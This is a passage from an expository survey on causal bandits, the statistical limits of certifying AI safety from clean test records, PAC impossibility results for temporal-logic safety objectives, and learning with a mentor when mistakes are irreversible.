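An agent's own inclinations can carry hidden information in the same way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a casino where hidden factors influence both which of two machines a player is inclined to choose and whether a machine pays. Players who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine, but players assigned to a machine at random win 30%. If players are equally often inclined towards each machine, those who play the one they are not inclined to choose must win 45% of the time. An ordinary bandit algorithm compares only the machines' overall averages, which are equal, so it has linear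 regret relative to the policy of always playing against inclination. An agent can avoid this by noting its inclination before acting and learning a separate average for each combination of inclination and action.

### Which hidden causes an agent must find

Lee and Bareinboim's procedure for listing the POMISs requires the causal graph, but Elahi and colleagues proved that an agent can list them correctly without finding every latent confounder. The agent must find every confounder between the reward and a variable that affects it. If such a variable, Z, shares no confounder with the reward, the agent must also test whether Z shares one with certain other variables. These are the group that Lee and Bareinboim's procedure builds after an intervention on Z's direct causes and on the variables already known to share a confounder with Z.

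With ten variables that affect the reward, the number of pairs to test ranges from 10 to 55, depending on the graph. In one example graph with five POMISs, an agent that overlooks a confounder between the reward and one of its causes will miss two of the POMISs, but it will miss none if the confounder is between two other variables.

Missing a confounder can cause linear regret because the agent may permanently discard the best action. Suppose an agent in the xor example overlooks the confounder between X2 and Y. It concludes that only the direct cause matters and never sets X1 again, so further trials cannot correct the mistake. It earns 0.5 per trial when it could earn 1, so its regret after T trials is T/2. An agent that discards nothing avoids this problem without any causal knowledge, but it may have to compare tens of thousands of interventions.

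Elahi and colleagues' algorithm has two phases. In the first, it intervenes on random sets of variables to find which ones affect the reward and how those variables affect one another. It then looks for the confounders that matter by checking whether outcomes differ between when a variable happens to take a value and when the agent sets it to that value, with other causes held fixed. In the xor example with X1 held at 1, Y is always 1 when X2 happens to be 1 but is 1 only half the time when the agent sets X2 to 1, which reveals the confounder. In the second phase, the algorithm lists the POMISs and runs UCB on them.

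The first phase scales polynomially with the number of variables. In a fixed environment, the second phase's regret grows only logarithmically with T, but the number of POMISs can grow exponentially with the number of variables that affect the reward.

This guarantee depends on *faithfulness*, which means that variables are independent only when the graph implies it, so influences never cancel exactly. It also depends on *minimum-gap* assumptions, which require every real influence to change some probability by more than ε, and every confounder to create a difference of more than γ between observing a variable and setting it. In addition, no possible event can be extremely rare. The agent needs to know these limits to decide how many trials to run, but it cannot confirm them with the same trials, because an influence ten times weaker than ε takes about a hundred times as many trials to detect.

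The xor example violates faithfulness. Because U2 is a fair coin, X2 is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever X1 is, so setting X1 appears to have no effect on X2. If U2 came up 1 in 51% of trials, this violation would disappear, but setting X1 would change the probability that X2 = 1 by only one percentage point. Elahi and colleagues set both gaps to 0.01 in their simulations and ran the bandit for around 10⁸ rounds, more trials than most hospitals or factories could supply. Their algorithm needed fewer samples than full discovery of the graph, but the difference shrank as confounders became more common.

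An agent that cannot tell which of several causal graphs is correct can keep every action that would be worth trying under at least one of them. *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits* (2025) suggests this for a simpler problem, in which there are no latent confounders and the agent controls one variable at a time.

### High reward without knowing the cause

*Additive Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph* (Malek, Aglietti and Chiappa, 2023) shows that finding the best intervention in an unknown graph can take a number of trials exponential in the number of direct causes of the reward, even without latent confounders. It also shows that if those causes contribute to the reward additively, an agent can find the best intervention without identifying them.

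*Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2026) proves that learning the causes and earning reward can conflict. In the simplest version of its construction, the agent can set one of three switches, X1, X2 and X3, per trial. All are off by default, but turning on X1 also turns on X2 and X3. One of the three is the direct cause of the reward, which averages 1 when that switch is on and 0 otherwise. Turning on X1 earns 1 on average whichever switch is the cause, so it doesn't help the agent identify the cause. Turning on X2 alone reveals whether X2 is the cause, but earns 0 on average if it is not.

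They prove that if the probability of naming the wrong causes after T trials falls as fast as exp(−T^a), regret must grow at least in proportion to T^a. An agent can identify the causes by trying all actions equally often. Its probability of error then falls exponentially with T, but its regret grows linearly.

The proof is another change-of-measure argument. Suppose X1 is the true cause. Only trials that turn on X2 alone distinguish this world from one in which X2 is the cause, and each loses one unit of reward. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, each such trial adds ½ to the divergence. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, an agent with error probability δ must run at least 2 ln(1/(4δ)) of these trials on average.

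For δ = 1%, that is between six and seven trials, so an agent with few candidates loses little reward in reaching moderate confidence. The loss grows quickly with the number of candidates. If any 3 of 20 variables might be the direct causes, there are 1,139 alternatives to the true set. Each needs its own test, even though that test looks uninformative, and the agent loses about 7,300 units of reward ruling them all out at the same level of confidence.

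Shahverdikondori and colleagues say they made the construction degenerate on purpose. If X2 sometimes stayed off when the agent turned on X1, the agent could see whether the reward disappeared too, and would learn about the cause while still choosing the best action. With a 1% failure rate, 10,000 trials would include about 100 such failures, which would weaken the conflict.

The example still shows that good performance does not prove that an agent has learned the causal structure. An agent that turns on X1 every time earns the maximum without any information about which switch matters. Its perfect record does not show whether it would still succeed if an engineer later disconnected X1 from the others. It would keep turning on X1, and would earn nothing if the cause was X2 or X3.

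The conflict is one reason to skip causal discovery, and a counting argument provides another. Suppose an agent can set 20 yes-or-no variables, and only three of them affect the reward, but it doesn't know which. There are more than a million complete settings, but at least one in eight gives those three variables their best values. A random sample of 37 settings therefore contains an optimal one with probability above 99%, and the agent can run UCB on the sample. In the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, this does as well as an agent that knew the three variables from the start. The agent still needs to know how many direct causes the reward has. Shahverdikondori and colleagues prove that without that number, no algorithm can match this worst-case performance for every possible number of causes.

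In experiments on random graphs with eight variables and one direct cause, their methods had less than a twentieth of the regret of either standard UCB or an algorithm that first searches for the cause. This setting favoured the search algorithm, which had only one cause to find. However, the versions they tested also reused each result for every other action consistent with the observed values. This shortcut improved average performance, but they warn that it can cause high regret in some environments.

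### Relying on a causal assumption that may be false

In the video game, an agent could learn in fewer trials because the score depended only on the animal. Suppose instead that both buttons produce the same mix of animals, but A wins 60% of the time and B 40%, whatever animal appears. Causal UCB pools results by animal, so it always gives the two buttons equal estimates. If its rule for breaking ties favours B, it will press B forever and average 0.2 fewer wins per trial than if it pressed A. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any number of actions above one, there is an environment like this in which the algorithm loses at least 1/120 per trial in the long run.

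Their algorithm is designed to benefit from the assumption when it is true and remain safe when it is false. It starts with some trials of every action, then follows causal UCB while checking whether each action's own average agrees with the pooled estimate. If the disagreement is too large to be chance, it switches permanently to ordinary UCB. Its regret is of order √(MT) when the assumption holds and never grows faster than about T^(3/4).

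However, complete protection is impossible. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose worst-case regret grows at the best possible rate, √(KT), must also have regret of that order in some environment where the assumption is true. The difficulty comes from small violations of the assumption, which take many trials to detect and reduce reward in the meantime.

Liu and colleagues found, up to logarithmic factors, the best possible trade-off between an algorithm's regret when the assumption holds and its worst-case regret. Unless worst-case regret is linear, the product of the two must be at least of order KT. With 100 actions and four animals, an agent with regret of order 2√T when the assumption holds must have worst-case regret of order 50√T. Ordinary UCB has regret of order 10√T in both cases, so the agent does five times better than UCB if the assumption is true but can do five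 times worse if it is false. An existing method for switching between algorithms achieves this trade-off, which improves on the T^(3/4) bound. The designer still has to decide how much worst-case regret to accept before knowing whether the assumption holds.

### Combining trials with old records

An agent cannot tell from records alone whether adjusting for a given set of variables removes confounding, but a few experiments can help it check. In *Causal Bandit Over Unknown Graphs*, Zhao and Zhou (2025) consider a farmer who can change the temperature, moisture or nutrients in a field but does not know how they affect one another. She has many records of past harvests but can run only a few experiments.

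For each factor, the algorithm estimates the effect on yield from the experiments. It also estimates the same effect from the records several times, adjusting for a different set of variables each time. It keeps the sets whose estimates agree with the experimental estimate to within sampling error and picks one of them. It then averages that set's estimate with the experimental one, weighting each by its sample size.

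The same earlier records provide information about every action. With enough of them and no latent confounders, the regret bound does not grow with the number of actions K, whereas the bound for ordinary UCB grows with √K. If latent confounders leave some actions with no valid set of variables to adjust for, the bound has an extra term that grows with the square root of the number of those actions. The analysis assumes linear relationships and normally distributed noise, but not faithfulness.

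It also assumes that every invalid set biases the answer by at least some fixed amount. Suppose yield has a standard deviation of 1 and the farmer has 400 experimental plots for one factor, so her direct estimate has a standard error of 0.05. She will probably reject a set that biases the answer by 0.3, but not one that biases it by 0.02. With a million records, the averaged estimate would be very precise but still wrong by about 0.02. This error matters only if the effects of the best two actions differ by about that much.

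When no adjustment is valid, confounded records can still limit the range of each action's expected reward, which can reduce the number of trials an agent needs. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, by Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, includes a procedure for using such records in bandit problems, a line of work that Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim developed. The agent can start from these ranges and ignore any optimistic estimate that exceeds an action's upper limit.

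In the earlier example of Manski's bounds, survival without the drug could be at most 70%. Suppose the agent gives the drug to 150 new patients and 80% survive. By Hoeffding's inequality, it can be 95% confident that the drug's true survival rate is above 70%, so it can conclude that giving the drug is better without withholding it from anyone. If only 60% had survived, the 70% limit would not have shown which action was better, and the agent would have had to try both.

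Manski's bounds alone cannot exclude an action before the first trial, but stronger assumptions can. In the example of the two doctors, an agent that trusted the rota would already know that the drug was better and would have nothing left to explore. Whether or not the agent makes stronger assumptions, a distribution shift between the old and new patients could make it reject the better action because of a bound that no longer holds. If it never tries that action, its own results will not reveal the mistake.

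## Why finite experience cannot certify safety over an unlimited future

An agent that compares actions can tolerate small errors in its estimates, because an action slightly worse than the best gives nearly as good a result. But a claim that the agent will never cause a disaster is false if it causes even one. The evidence for such a claim is usually a set of trials without a disaster, and how strongly those trials support it depends on how long the claim must hold.

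### Three million clean trials

Suppose an agent fails with the same unknown probability p in every trial, independently of the other trials. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the number of clean trials that would make a failure rate of p implausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works for small p because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians call it the *rule of three*. If n trials produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. For a rate below one in a million, the exact formula gives 2,995,731 trials with no failures. If one failure occurs, the same claim requires about 4.7 million trials.

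The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate of one in a million trials or higher has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that the agent is safe.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to the sets of harmful prompts that developers use to test language models. A clean result on the 520 prompts of the widely used AdvBench set supports the claim that the harm rate is below 0.57%. For the largest of the eight sets Kaur examined, which has 2,100 prompts, a clean result lowers that bound to 0.14%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a reliability benchmark for AI agents, uses the same rule to plan a few hundred runs per test condition, enough to claim that an agent does damage in under 1% of runs.

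A clean record is also less useful for distinguishing between two harm rates when both are very low. Kaur compares a harm rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05% and finds that 520 clean results are 77% as probable under the higher rate as under the lower. When both rates are a hundred times smaller, the figure is 99.7%, so the same record provides almost no evidence about which rate is correct.

The rule also gives the amount of testing needed to support a claim about a fixed period. For an agent to have a 99% chance of making H decisions without failing, its failure rate per decision can be at most about 0.01/H. Showing this takes roughly 300H test decisions without a failure. For ten years of operation, that means about 3,000 years of testing. A developer could instead run 3,000 copies for a year, but only if the copies are independent tests.

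### Dependent trials and changed conditions

Copies of one program share its bugs, and test cases often come from a few templates, so trial results can be correlated. If trials come in groups of m, with correlation ρ between results in the same group, n trials carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent trials. Kaur calculates that groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 reduce the effective number of trials to 29% of the actual number. The three million trials needed would then become about ten million. This correction is approximate and assumes that testers can estimate the correlation.

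A hidden condition shared by all trials can distort safety estimates even more. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) examines tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task, such as acquiring resources. Evaluators start the agent from a prepared state before each step and count its successes. Suppose a hidden factor, fixed for each deployment, makes every attempt succeed in 1% of deployments and every attempt fail in the rest. Separate tests of two steps would each show a 1% success rate, which suggests a 0.01% chance of completing both in two attempts, when the true chance is 1%.

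Even without hidden factors, the same clean record can support very different claims, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In one example, a task has four steps and the agent has failed all ten attempts at each. The evaluators want to claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. The record supports this claim for up to 169 attempts (185 with a computer-assisted bound) if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

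Under distribution shift, a clean test record can provide no evidence of safety in use. Kaur gives a simple example in which harm occurs only on inputs that the test almost never draws and users almost always supply. An agent can then pass every test and still fail close to 100% of the time in use. Testers therefore need a separate argument that links test conditions to conditions of use. Learning adds another difficulty, because each update replaces the policy that the trials tested.

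### The jump at zero

All of these problems concern a limited number of trials. For an unlimited future, even perfectly independent trials under constant conditions are not enough.

If an agent fails with probability q at each step, its chance of surviving t steps is (1 − q)^t. This chance is 1 for every t if q is zero, but if q is positive, however small, the chance shrinks towards zero as t grows. The probability of staying safe for ever is therefore 1 if q is zero and 0 otherwise.

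| Steps | Chance of no failure if q = 0 | Chance of no failure if q is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100% | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 37% |
| 10 billion | 100% | 0.005% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0 |

At one decision a second, a million steps take less than 12 days and a billion take about 32 years. Suppose a checker has watched an agent take a million steps without failing and must decide whether to certify it as safe for ever. The perfectly safe agent always produces this record, and the unsafe agent, which is certain to fail eventually, produces it 99.9% of the time. Any rule that certifies the safe agent with probability c must therefore certify the unsafe agent with probability at least 0.999c. If the checker limits the chance of certifying the unsafe agent to 5%, the chance of certifying the safe agent is at most about 5.005%.

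A longer test can rule out smaller failure rates, but safety over an unlimited future requires a rate of exactly zero. After n steps without a failure, the rule of three still leaves an upper limit of 3/n on the rate. Three billion such steps would make a rate of one in a billion implausible, but they would be only weak evidence against a rate of one in a trillion.

Prior beliefs do not help much either. If someone starts out thinking that rates of zero and one in a billion are equally likely, the million clean steps would raise their probability of zero from 50% to about 50.03%. Someone who initially gave no probability to a rate of exactly zero would never come to believe it, however many clean steps they saw.

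The jump depends on q not shrinking over time. If an agent's chance of failing is 1% in its first year and halves each year after that, it has at least a 98% chance of never failing. But a finite record cannot establish that the risk will keep halving, because that is also a claim about an unlimited future.

### Objectives that no algorithm can learn on schedule

Computer scientists have turned this observation into theorems about learning. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for stating requirements on how a system behaves over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". In its most common form, linear temporal logic, a requirement such as "the pole always stays up" is either true or false of each infinite sequence of events.

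*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no PAC algorithm exists for safety requirements in an unknown MDP. A PAC algorithm, as defined there, keeps proposing policies, and with high probability at most N of them are worse than the best policy by more than a tolerance ε. N may depend on the number of states and actions, the requirement, ε and the permitted risk of error, but not on the environment's transition probabilities.

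The proof uses a family of small environments. An agent starts in a safe state, where it can stay or move permanently to another safe state. In the world Stay, the starting state is safe forever, but the other state sends the agent to an unsafe state with probability δ at each step. In the world Move, the two are reversed. In either world, one choice keeps the agent safe forever and the other is certain to end in failure eventually.

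1. Suppose a PAC algorithm exists. For a tolerance below one half and a 10% risk of error, it promises at most N bad policies in any environment of this size.
2. Choose δ so small that the first 2N + 1 samples have at least a 90% chance of containing no failure. If N were a million, a δ of one in twenty million would do.
3. In each world, the algorithm then has at least an 80% chance of seeing no failure and still proposing mostly good policies.
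4. While no failure occurs, the samples look the same in both worlds. On such samples, the algorithm must therefore propose mostly policies that suit Stay with probability at least 80%, and mostly policies that suit Move with probability at least 80%.
5. No policy is good in both worlds, so these two events exclude each other. Their probabilities cannot add up to 160%, and the algorithm cannot exist.

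This is a two-model argument in which the evidence is nearly, but not exactly, identical. It depends on choosing δ after the algorithm has set N, because for any fixed δ, enough samples would reveal the dangerous state.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) identifies exactly which temporal-logic requirements a PAC algorithm can learn. These are the *finitary* requirements, for which the first H steps, for some fixed H, always determine whether the agent has met the requirement. "The pole stays up for 100 steps" is finitary. "The pole always stays up" is not, because a pole that has stayed up so far could fall at the next step. "The car eventually reaches the goal" is not finitary either, because a car that hasn't reached the goal yet could still do so later.

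For every requirement that is not finitary, some pattern of events can repeat any number of times without settling whether the requirement is met, because what happens next could still decide it either way. Yang and colleagues build two environments that repeat such a pattern until a rare transition, of probability p, ends it. The same action then leads to success in one environment and failure in the other. By the two-model argument, a learner that has not seen the transition errs at least half the time in one of the two environments. After N samples, the chance that it has not seen the transition is at least (1 − p)^N. Keeping the risk of a wrong choice below 5% therefore requires ½(1 − p)^N ≤ 0.05, or about 2.3/p samples. The rule of three gives a slightly higher figure, 3/p, because it leaves out the factor of ½, which allows for a lucky guess.

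This lower bound applies even if the learner can freely sample any action in any state, so better exploration cannot remove it. Yang and colleagues also tested existing learning algorithms on such environments and found that the algorithms needed more samples as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

Estimating the environment accurately and planning with the estimate does not avoid the problem. Alur and colleagues describe an environment in which one policy is certain to stay safe. If a model of that environment contains errors, however small, in its transition probabilities, the best policy according to the model may have no chance of staying safe in the actual environment.

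### Knowledge that restores a guarantee

The proofs rely on transitions whose probabilities can be positive but arbitrarily small. Knowing the smallest positive transition probability in the environment, p_min, rules this out, because every transition must then have a probability of either zero or at least p_min.

*Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) used p_min to check systems that make no choices. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) extended the idea to MDPs. Its algorithm must decide whether an agent that keeps circling among a few states could ever leave them. If an action had an exit, the probability of not seeing it in n tries would be at most (1 − p_min)^n. With a p_min of 1%, that probability is below 0.1% after 688 tries, and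 the algorithm can then assume the agent will never leave.

Ashok and colleagues ran the algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmark problems to bound the probability of reaching a target. The gap between its upper and lower bounds fell below 0.1 in six problems, but in five the bounds were still 0 and 1. When they also gave the algorithm the number of possible outcomes for each action, the gap fell below 0.1 in all 16. With that number, the algorithm can sample an action until every outcome has occurred.

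Sometimes people know p_min. Ashok and colleagues mention chemical reactions, whose rates typically have known bounds, and computer models whose code contains the probabilities. In a hospital or on a road, nobody can confirm a proposed p_min from experience, because the clean record would look the same if the environment also contained a transition with a probability of one in a billion. Observations can only refute the proposed value, by revealing a rarer transition. If the 688 tries above were based on a p_min of 1% but the real exit had a probability of one in a million, there would be a 99.9% chance of never seeing it in those tries.

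Knowing the *mixing time*, which is roughly the number of steps an environment needs to settle into its long-run behaviour, also restores a guarantee. An agent that fails once in a billion steps takes about a billion steps to settle into its long-run state, which is failure, so a mixing time of a thousand steps would rule out this case. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) gives an algorithm that needs a number of samples that grows only polynomially with a time horizon T. Its policy meets the task's requirement within T steps almost as often as the best policy does over unlimited time, provided that T is long enough for the environment to settle. This condition is difficult to check because, as Ashok and colleagues point out, computing the mixing time is at least as hard as the verification problem it is supposed to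 help with.

Choosing a finite horizon requires no such knowledge, because the people making the safety claim decide how long it lasts. They can promise safety for ten years and pay for the testing. The promise doesn't cover anything after the tenth year unless they later extend it with new evidence.

Discounting gives later steps less weight. If each step counts for 99% of the one before, a failure rate of one in a billion per step has a total expected weight of about one in ten million. The objective no longer jumps when the failure rate reaches zero, and efficient PAC algorithms for it exist. These algorithms don't solve the original problem, because an agent can score almost perfectly on the discounted objective and still be certain to fail eventually. A designer can raise the discount factor until distant failures matter, but Alur and colleagues note that the known translations of temporal-logic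 requirements into discounted rewards are correct only when the discount factor is above a threshold that depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

Determining whether an agent can stay safe with certainty does not require exact probabilities. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that the states from which an agent can meet a requirement with probability 1 depend only on which transitions are possible. It therefore helps to know that an interlock rules out a transition, as in the lever example, because no number of clean trials could establish that.

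### Correct in the end, at an unknown time

Palasamudram and colleagues also give an algorithm for *reachability* that does not require p_min. Reachability is the objective of eventually getting to a target state, and other temporal-logic objectives reduce to it. Yang and colleagues' theorem rules out a PAC guarantee for reachability, but the algorithm has an *asymptotic guarantee*, meaning that with probability 1 its policies are optimal from some point onwards.

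At each stage k, the algorithm guesses that p_min is 1/2^k and sets both the permitted error and the risk of exceeding it to 1/2^k. If the true p_min is one in a billion, the guess is low enough from stage 30 on, and each of those stages has a valid PAC guarantee. Eventually the permitted error is also smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, so any policy within that error is optimal. Because the risks add up to a finite number, the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that, with probability 1, only finitely many stages exceed their permitted error.

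This happens at some stage in every environment, but the algorithm never identifies that stage. A PAC guarantee specifies a number of samples that is enough in every environment it covers, so a user knows when to stop. An asymptotic guarantee establishes only that each environment has some sufficient number, which may be a thousand or a trillion.

The experiments show the same gap between finding a good policy and proving that it is good. Across nine benchmarks, the policies' performance typically settled by stage 2. On one of them, a standard puzzle about philosophers sharing forks, the algorithm's bounds on the achievable probability began to tighten only around stage 16. These runs used practical shortcuts, whereas the theory could require more than 10^103 simulations at stage 30 for an environment with ten states and two actions, if the agent explores at random a tenth of the time.

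Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, prove an asymptotic guarantee for a simpler algorithm that never estimates transition probabilities. They consider such a guarantee close to the best possible for temporal-logic objectives. Their proof assumes that the agent cannot cycle forever without reaching a final state. Any known MDP can be converted to this form by merging the states among which the agent could cycle forever. In an unknown MDP, finding those states requires, once again, distinguishing a probability of zero from a very small one.

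The worlds Stay and Move show the practical limits of an asymptotic guarantee. A learner with a simulator could try both states repeatedly, pick one at random until it saw a failure, and then choose the other for good. With probability 1, it would eventually settle on the right choice. But if δ is one in a billion, it would need an average of about a billion steps in the dangerous state to see the failure, and until then its choice would be random. It also learns by entering the unsafe state, which is harmless in a simulator that can be restarted.

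## Learning when a single mistake cannot be undone

Outside a simulator, an agent cannot restart after a fatal error, so it cannot safely find out whether an action is fatal by trying it. Yet most algorithms with proven regret bounds learn by trying everything, and their proofs assume, in some form, that the agent can recover from any mistake.

### How regret bounds assume recovery

The bandit bounds described earlier need only a limit on the loss from any one trial. In an MDP, an action also affects which states the agent can reach later, so an action with little immediate loss can eliminate all later reward. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. An agent receives a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it takes action b, it moves to a state where it receives 0 forever, which Kosoy calls a *trap*. Another environment has the same structure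 with a and b exchanged. The two-model argument shows that the agent's first action is wrong with probability at least 1/2 in one of the two environments. A wrong first action loses about T units of reward over T steps, so regret grows linearly.

Standard results exclude traps by assumption. Some assume that the agent is reset to its starting state after each episode. Others assume that the agent can reach every state from every other, or a slightly weaker condition called *weak communication*, under which the best long-run average reward does not depend on where the agent starts. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) describes weak communication as a standard assumption and gives an example in which, without further assumptions, no learner can succeed.

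A less obvious approach redefines regret by comparing the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent in a trap then has no further regret, because every policy does equally badly there. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret in this sense across a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. For example, if one of two actions is fatal, an agent that picks between them at random in 1% of its steps has a 99.3% chance of taking the fatal one within 1,000 steps.

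### Why asymptotically optimal agents try everything

An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position, in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. This is a weaker requirement than low regret over a whole lifetime, because it ignores reward the agent has already lost. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study such agents when no course of action in the true environment leads towards maximal reward forever, a condition they call *No Heaven*. They prove that any given event then either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either is eventually destroyed or permanently loses every recognisable opportunity to bring about its own destruction,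 which they call incapacitation.

The proof uses an imaginary environment that matches everything the agent has seen.

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action n times and then gives it up, although opportunities to try it keep arising.
2. The imaginary environment is identical to the true one until attempt n + 1, which brings maximal reward forever. The agent never makes that attempt, so its record is the same in both.
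3. In the imaginary environment, the agent keeps passing up maximal reward. By No Heaven, what it actually earns stays below the maximum, so it is not asymptotically optimal there.
4. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore never gives anything up for good. If a course of action destroys it with probability at least ε each time, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks towards zero.

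Step 2 works only if the agent must do well in every computable environment. If an engineer knows that a machine contains no hidden jackpot, the agent can ignore that possibility, and the theorem no longer applies. Incapacitation can also be harmless. Cohen and colleagues say that "incapacitation" would be the wrong word for a chess program that cannot destroy itself.

An agent that weighs risks against benefits may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always earns 1/2. The other action either earns 0 forever, which the agent initially considers 50% likely, or earns 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt is worth at most 0.455, so the agent keeps to the safe action. Even if the uncertain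 action starts earning 1 at step 200, the agent never finds out. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, although it means that the agent is not asymptotically optimal.

### Payoffs as chances of survival

If an agent would have to run fatal experiments to match the best possible policy, it can instead aim to match a *mentor*, a person or trusted program that it can ask for help. Plaut and colleagues based their two theorems about asking for help on a model of this kind.

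In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input x, a list of n numbers that describes its situation. It then chooses an action y or asks the mentor, who has a fixed policy π^m and takes the action π^m(x) on the agent's behalf. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through all the rounds is therefore the product of the payoffs, and regret is the difference between the mentor's product and the agent's:

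R_T = Π_t μ_t(x_t, π^m(x_t)) − Π_t μ_t(x_t, y_t)

Plaut and colleagues want both this total and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. The usual target, an average loss per round that approaches zero, would be too weak. An agent whose risk per round is 1/√T meets it, but when T is 10,000 that risk is 1%, and the chance of surviving every round is about e^(−100).

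The agent never observes payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions, and it needs some reason to apply them to new inputs. The model provides one through *local generalization*, which requires that for some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, π^m(x)) − μ(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

The left side is the change in safety when the agent faces x but uses the mentor's answer for x′. The closer the two inputs are, the smaller this change must be. For example, the right response to a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also safe for a 3.1 mm spot. If the danger rises sharply at 3 mm, the description of the input must put the two spots far apart.

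### Guessing where nobody has asked

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove their impossibility theorem for inputs drawn uniformly and independently between 0 and 1, with only two actions. The theorem holds even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of inputs in advance.

The proof divides the inputs into f sections of equal width, and a coin toss determines which action is right in each section. The right action has a payoff of 1. The wrong action has a payoff of 1 at the edges of the section, falling linearly to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions carry no risk at the edges, the right action can differ from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The mentor always takes the right action, so it is certain to survive.

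Asking in one section gives the agent no information about any other. Suppose there are 10⁸ rounds, 10⁴ queries and 10⁶ sections, with L = 1.

1. The queries fall in at most 10,000 sections, so at least 99% of sections have none.
2. In those sections the agent can only guess, so it is wrong in about half of all rounds, or 5 × 10⁷.
3. The risk from a wrong action is at most one in two million and averages L/(4f), or one in four million.
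4. The risks add up to about 12.5, so the chance of survival is roughly exp(−12.5), or four in a million.

The number of sections matters because the agent can ask in all of them if there are too few, and each mistake is nearly harmless if there are too many.

| Sections | Share without a query | Average risk of a wrong action | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0%, if the agent asks once in each | 1 in 40,000 | 100% |
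| 10⁶ | 99% | 1 in 4 million | about 4 in a million |
| 10⁸ | 99.99% | 1 in 400 million | about 88% |

The proof therefore sets the number of sections between the number of queries and the number of rounds. If the share of rounds with a query approaches zero, this is always possible, and the worst-case chance of survival approaches zero as T grows. To cover every algorithm, the proof uses cruder estimates than the averages above. For the same numbers, these estimates show only that the chance of survival is at most about 46%.

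None of the agent's mistakes would look dangerous on its own. By the rule of three, the agent would need about six million trials without a failure to show that an action's risk is below one in two million, and it would need separate trials for every section.

### Asking when the input is unfamiliar

The construction requires a mentor whose policy could follow any pattern of actions across the sections. Plaut and colleagues prove their positive result for mentors whose policy belongs to a simpler class, which the agent must know. They measure simplicity by *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. Rules of the form "start vasopressin above a certain dose of norepinephrine" have a VC dimension of 1 because no such rule starts the drug at a lower dose and withholds it at a higher one.

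A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are *smooth*, meaning that for some fixed σ, no region of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the theorem instead requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes such an adversary can force on the best learner. Threshold rules have infinite Littlestone dimension because the adversary can keep choosing doses ever closer to the threshold.

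The algorithm combines a standard learning method with a check for unfamiliar inputs.

1. It keeps a weight for each policy in a finite list that approximates the class. In a small random share of rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. In other rounds, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and looks at the action that the policy proposes.
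3. It finds the most similar recorded input for which the mentor chose that same action. If even this input is too different, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The learning method limits how often the agent differs from the mentor, and the familiarity check limits the danger each time it does. For one-dimensional inputs, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent differs from the mentor in about T^(1/3) of T rounds, at a risk of about T^(−2/3) each. Total regret is therefore about T^(−1/3), and the agent makes about T^(5/6) queries. With 10⁸ rounds, these rates give a 0.2% loss in the chance of survival and a query in 4.6% of rounds, though the constants could make both figures much larger.

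The rates get worse quickly with more dimensions. With n dimensions, regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and queries grow as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) over T rounds. The vasopressin program used 14 changing measurements. If each counts as a dimension, 10⁸ rounds give a regret of about 0.53 and a query in 73% of rounds, which is a very weak guarantee. Describing patients with fewer dimensions would help, provided that patients with similar descriptions still need similar treatment.

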